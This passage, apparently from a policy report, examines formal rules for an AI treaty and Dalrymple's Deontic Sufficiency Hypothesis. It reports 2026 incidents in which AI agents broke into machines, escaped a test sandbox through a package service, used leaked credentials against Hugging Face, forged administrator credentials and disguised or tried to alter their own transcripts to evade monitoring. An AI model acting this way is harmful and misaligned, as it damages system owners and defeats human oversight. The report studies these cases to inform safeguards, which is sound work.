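for every AI system s, machine h and time t, if s gains access to h at t, then the owner of h had given permission for it before t.

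This is a safety property, and it passes the neutrality test because nobody has to judge what the agent wrote. It also leaves out intention. In the Anthropic incidents, the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning, while Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. That difference matters a great deal to anyone assessing the models, but in both cases an agent entered a machine without the owner's permission.

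The formula has to define "permission" in terms of a decision by the owner. If permission meant only that the machine let the agent in, many break-ins would comply with the specification. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used login details that its users had accidentally left in public view, and the site accepted them.

The British case is harder. Anyone may propose a change to an open software project, so the agent needed nobody's permission. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. If those terms defined permission, a company could change what the treaty forbids by editing its terms, and an AI assistant that opened an account under a made-up name could put its country in breach. If they didn't, the rule would miss the deception of real people, which was most of what alarmed AISI. The Global Call's sample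 rule against AI systems posing as humans would fit this case better.

#### What a proof could have prevented

As with replication, the proof would have to be about the software around the model. Engineers could try to prove that this software lets an agent reach only machines on an agreed list, Z.

At OpenAI, the agents were allowed to contact the package service, and they got it to pass their requests on to the internet. Such a proof would therefore have to cover indirect connections. Let R be the set of machines that an agent can reach through any chain of connections. The proof has to show that every machine in R is on Z, not only the machines the agent contacts directly. If the agent can contact one service that forwards anything to anywhere, R is practically the whole internet.

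OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. A proof should do better than testing against such flaws. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple argued that software isolation unhackable by any AI is possible, and cited HACMS, an American military research programme, as a demonstration. He expected the engineering effort to be large. A general-purpose package service might be too complicated to prove secure, and the test environment would then need a much simpler one.

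A certificate would not have helped Anthropic, because it would have assumed that the internet connection was closed. It would not have helped in Britain either, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI now plans to make its testers justify such access each time.

#### States that spy on each other

American and Chinese intelligence services both break into foreign computers. The rule as written would require each government to forbid its own spies to use AI and to let its rival check, and neither government is likely to do either.

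The rule could exempt intrusions that a person has ordered:

for every unauthorised access e by an AI system, there is an order that covers e, and an authorised human signed it before e.

This version would forbid what happened in the published incidents, since nobody ordered those intrusions, but it would not restrict espionage. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping set a precedent for dividing hacking this way in September 2015, when they agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Their agreement did not cover ordinary spying.

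If one state catches an agent from the other in its network, the accused state could show that it kept the rule only by producing the order, which would mean confessing to espionage. If there was no order, it would have to admit that a company on its territory had lost control of an agent. Many governments would rather say nothing. The rule therefore looks more workable as a parallel duty than as something rivals prove to each other. Each state would enforce it on its own companies and use the incident channel for any agents that get through.

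### Harms with no moment of breach

A safety property needs an event that someone can identify in a record, but several of the harms people fear most from AI consist of acts that are each acceptable on their own.

**Mass persuasion.** A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* suggested that an AI propaganda campaign that makes people "effectively insane" would be among the hardest catastrophes to specify. To check whether an argument misleads someone, a checker would need an account of what that person ought to believe or value, and rival governments disagree sharply about this. They could agree to require a label on every message an AI system sends, and a program could check for the label, but labelled messages could still persuade people.

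A compute limit would not address concentration of power, because it leaves existing chips and models with their current owners. A rule that no operator may control more than, say, a fifth of the world's AI chips would be easy to write, but the governments asked to sign it may hope to exceed that share themselves. Proofs could make the problem worse, because a certificate that an AI system obeys only the people on its list is as valid for a secret police force as for a hospital.

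People could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that people keep some influence over economies, governments and culture partly because these depend on human work and participation. As AI takes over those roles, there is less pressure to serve human interests.

States could write a formula here too, such as a requirement that wages never fall below 40 per cent of national income, and statisticians could tell when a country broke it. But no particular AI system would have broken the rule, and a government could comply by paying people to do pointless work. The Existential Risk Observatory, which published the treaty proposal by Scholefield and colleagues, puts gradual disempowerment, mass unemployment and lasting extreme inequality outside the proposal's scope, and suggests that a separate framework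 convention might deal with them.

**Military use.** The formula for autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks would keep an attack within limits that an officer had signed, but it leaves open how much destruction those limits could allow. The Existential Risk Observatory wants its treaty to cover military models as well as civilian ones. That would require inspectors in military data centres, which would be hard to accept for states that refuse to describe their command systems to each other.

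AI agents that do research can weaken the compute limit by finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The number of operations needed now falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ operations would fall under the draft treaty's reporting threshold in a little over four years. If automated research sped this up to tenfold a year, it would take two years. The schedule suggested earlier, which lowers the limit threefold each year, would by then leave the limit about eleven times too high. Governments could require a human signature for every large training run that an AI system starts, but that rule wouldn't cover research that makes smaller runs sufficient.

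| Risk | Compute limit | Replication rule | Weapons-knowledge rule | No unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes and spreads | Delays it | Covers copies of secret weights | – | Covers hijacked machines |
| Terrorists make a weapon with AI help | Delays it | Helps against theft of models | Covers it, through rules on data and access | Helps against theft of models |
| Agents attack computers | Delays it | – | – | Covers intrusion, misses deceit |
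| Mass persuasion | Weak, since small models can be trained to persuade | – | – | – |
| Concentration of power | May protect the leader | May strengthen the owner's control | – | – |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Delays it | – | – | – |
| Military use | Delays it, if inspectors can enter military sites | – | Little, since states can keep the knowledge | Covers only attacks that nobody ordered |
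| Automated AI research | Loses force as research speeds up | – | – | – |

The compute limit is somewhat relevant to every row because it doesn't target a particular harm. It slows anything that depends on larger training runs, both beneficial and harmful, and how long the delay lasts depends on how fast methods improve. The other three rules are much more reliable where they apply, but they do little against persuasion, gradual disempowerment or automated research.

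### Could a short list of properties be enough?

Dalrymple, who uses the name davidad online, has argued that a specification could leave out most of what people care about and still prevent the worst outcomes. He set out this idea, the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, in a 2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. "Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions. He added in 2024 that his later programme for ARIA had largely overtaken the draft, but the draft remains the plainest statement of the argument.

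Take a world model and consider each course of events, τ, that it allows over some finite period. The hypothesis is that there are features f₁, f₂ and so on, each a number that is zero or negative, such that:

- people can understand the features,
- if every feature of τ is close to zero, humanity very probably survives, and
- it is feasible, with high probability, to keep them all at zero.

The rules in this report fit the format. One feature could be minus the number of model copies running on unlisted machines, and another minus the number of operations above the limit. But the hypothesis asserts only that some adequate list exists, not that the three candidate rules make up one, and the coverage table gives reasons to doubt that they do. The incidents of 2026 don't refute the hypothesis itself, because it concerns survival and nobody died.

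*Safety first*, a post explaining the hypothesis, repeats Dalrymple's analogy that people who know nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. The analogy works because doctors know how sound pressure damages ears. But even a good limit on volume can omit harms that don't come from loudness, such as a riot started by a speech at 60 decibels.

#### Boundaries between agents

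Dalrymple's main candidate for the features is based on a boundary around each person. Mathematically, this boundary is a Markov blanket, a layer of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the state of the layer, learning more about the outside tells you nothing further about the inside. For a person, the layer is roughly the skin and the senses. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple as saying that a rule against crossing boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer, which arises within the boundary.

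*Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* collects his remarks on how an AI system might enforce such a rule. He imagined a "night watchman", an AI that provides only basic security. Its score would be the lowest score of any citizen, based on how far that citizen's boundary is intact and how far they have basic natural resources. If three citizens score 0, −1 and −6, the AI scores −6, and benefits to the first two can't raise it.

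The best counterexample to specifications that only prohibit crossing boundaries comes from *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*. Suppose AI systems take over the whole economy and wait until people have forgotten how to run it. The systems then stop maintaining it and people die, though no AI system has crossed anyone's boundary. A commenter replied that if an AI had promised to support people, stopping would break an agreement and amount to theft.

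The reply may be right as ethics, but it means the specification's list has to include promises. A treaty could require that no AI system stop running an essential service without two years' notice. That is a safety property, and it would rule out the version of the story in which the systems stop suddenly, but two years would not be enough if people needed ten to relearn the work. Kulveit and his co-authors' worry is also broader than the counterexample, since people could lose their influence while the machines kept running perfectly.

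Persuasion also seems to get past boundaries, because a manipulative argument reaches people through their eyes and ears like any other argument. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes keeping the powerful AI in a box, where it would produce only plans, with proofs that they meet the specification. Its world model would be deliberately vague about how people respond to anything, so it would have no way to find a plan that works by manipulating them. Dalrymple conceded that someone could misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how people react to language. He proposed controlling who has enough computing power to do this, which brings back the compute limit and its difficulties.

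Rival governments might also disagree about what a boundary is. Beijing could regard foreign broadcasts to its citizens as an intrusion, while Washington could regard blocking them as one. Defining a boundary would then raise the dispute about speech that narrow specifications are supposed to avoid.

#### What else has to be true

Dalrymple wrote that the plan also depends on other hypotheses, including that people can build a world model that is accurate enough about the dangers and that human experts understand as well as they understand existing science. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, building it would be among the most ambitious scientific projects in history. In July, OpenAI was wrong about what its agents could reach from one test environment, and Anthropic was wrong about whether another test environment had an internet connection.

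Dalrymple answers that the world model would be a set of models wide enough to include something close to reality, and that the proof would have to hold in the worst of them. This improves on a single description. But a set wide enough to include "any service may forward traffic in a way nobody has thought of" would rule out connecting the agent to any service. He accepts that the proof might fail in this way, but argues that the result would be an AI that nobody deploys, which he considers disappointing rather than disastrous. Among rival states, this could still be dangerous if one of them decided to deploy its system without a proof.

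Proofs would also have to work for powerful AI. Dalrymple has said that he doesn't expect existing methods to scale well and is counting on AI to help find the proofs. The verification competitions described earlier used tiny controllers and picture classifiers, which supports his doubts about existing methods but doesn't show whether AI will overcome their limits.

It is also unclear how long the list would have to stay adequate. Dalrymple wrote that the first coalition might set the time limit for its AI at some number of decades. But *Safety first* quotes an account in which he was optimistic about finding properties that ensure safety for a few weeks, until people find something better. In that account, relying on a partial solution for decades "could be risky". A treaty would last much closer to decades than to weeks.

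Rivals would find the night watchman itself hardest to accept. An AI able to guarantee every citizen's security could also overrule both governments. Dalrymple acknowledged that any failure of its safeguards would be final. He also wanted countries to negotiate the system's objectives without a world government, but the United States and China can't yet agree on what to call the technology. The hypothesis is more useful to them as a standard for judging lists of rules than as a plan.

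### False assurance and the partial floor

A proof of a narrow property could do harm if officials took it for a proof of safety. The limits of tests are better understood. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A proof does certify something, but more people would probably hear the words "mathematically proved" than the assumptions behind them.

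A partial safeguard can mislead competent people, as happened at OpenAI over the summer. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Security staff closed the route they knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, and within days the agents had found another way out. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May, but the people who led the response didn't know what it meant. OpenAI was monitoring its agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

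The agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, because they wrongly assumed that OpenAI would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined disguised some of what the agent had done, always on a small scale. Agents also forged administrator credentials. Every formula in this report relies on a log or a signature, so these would have to be kept where the agents can't reach them, and a certificate can only assume that this has been done.

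A proved rule could do more harm than good if it gives governments false assurance. Suppose the rule removes a share s of the total risk, and governments then relax, so that the remaining risk is multiplied by g. The rule still helps as long as (1 − s) × g is less than 1. If it removes a quarter of the risk, the rest can grow by up to a third before the benefit disappears. If it removes a tenth, the rest can grow by only about 11 per cent. Nobody knows these numbers for AI, but the less risk a rule removes, the more modestly governments need to describe it.

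Supporters of narrow rules can answer that more rules could be added later. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions as part of work on a limit well short of a test ban, and the experience helped both sides accept inspection. Dalrymple proposed adding missing rules before anything goes wrong, by showing people simulated consequences and using their reactions to identify safety properties that the drafters forgot. He also pointed out that laws have grown this way, through clear prohibitions on acts that everyone recognises as bad.

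The companies' response to the incidents is some evidence for this view. By late August OpenAI required monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and testing that gives tools to models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That is already close to a formal specification:

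for every severe alert a, within 30 minutes of a, either a named person has cleared it or the activity has stopped.

A program could check this, and two governments could both accept it without agreeing about the agents' politics, although they would need to agree on what makes an alert severe. A negotiator probably would not have proposed it in the spring.

OpenAI wrote the rule because agents broke into a company and the company noticed. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A minimum set of rules that grows after each visible failure should eventually cover break-ins, escapes and stolen weights, if the early failures are survivable. Mass persuasion and the slow loss of human influence may never produce an incident report, so this process may never prompt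 governments to add rules against them.
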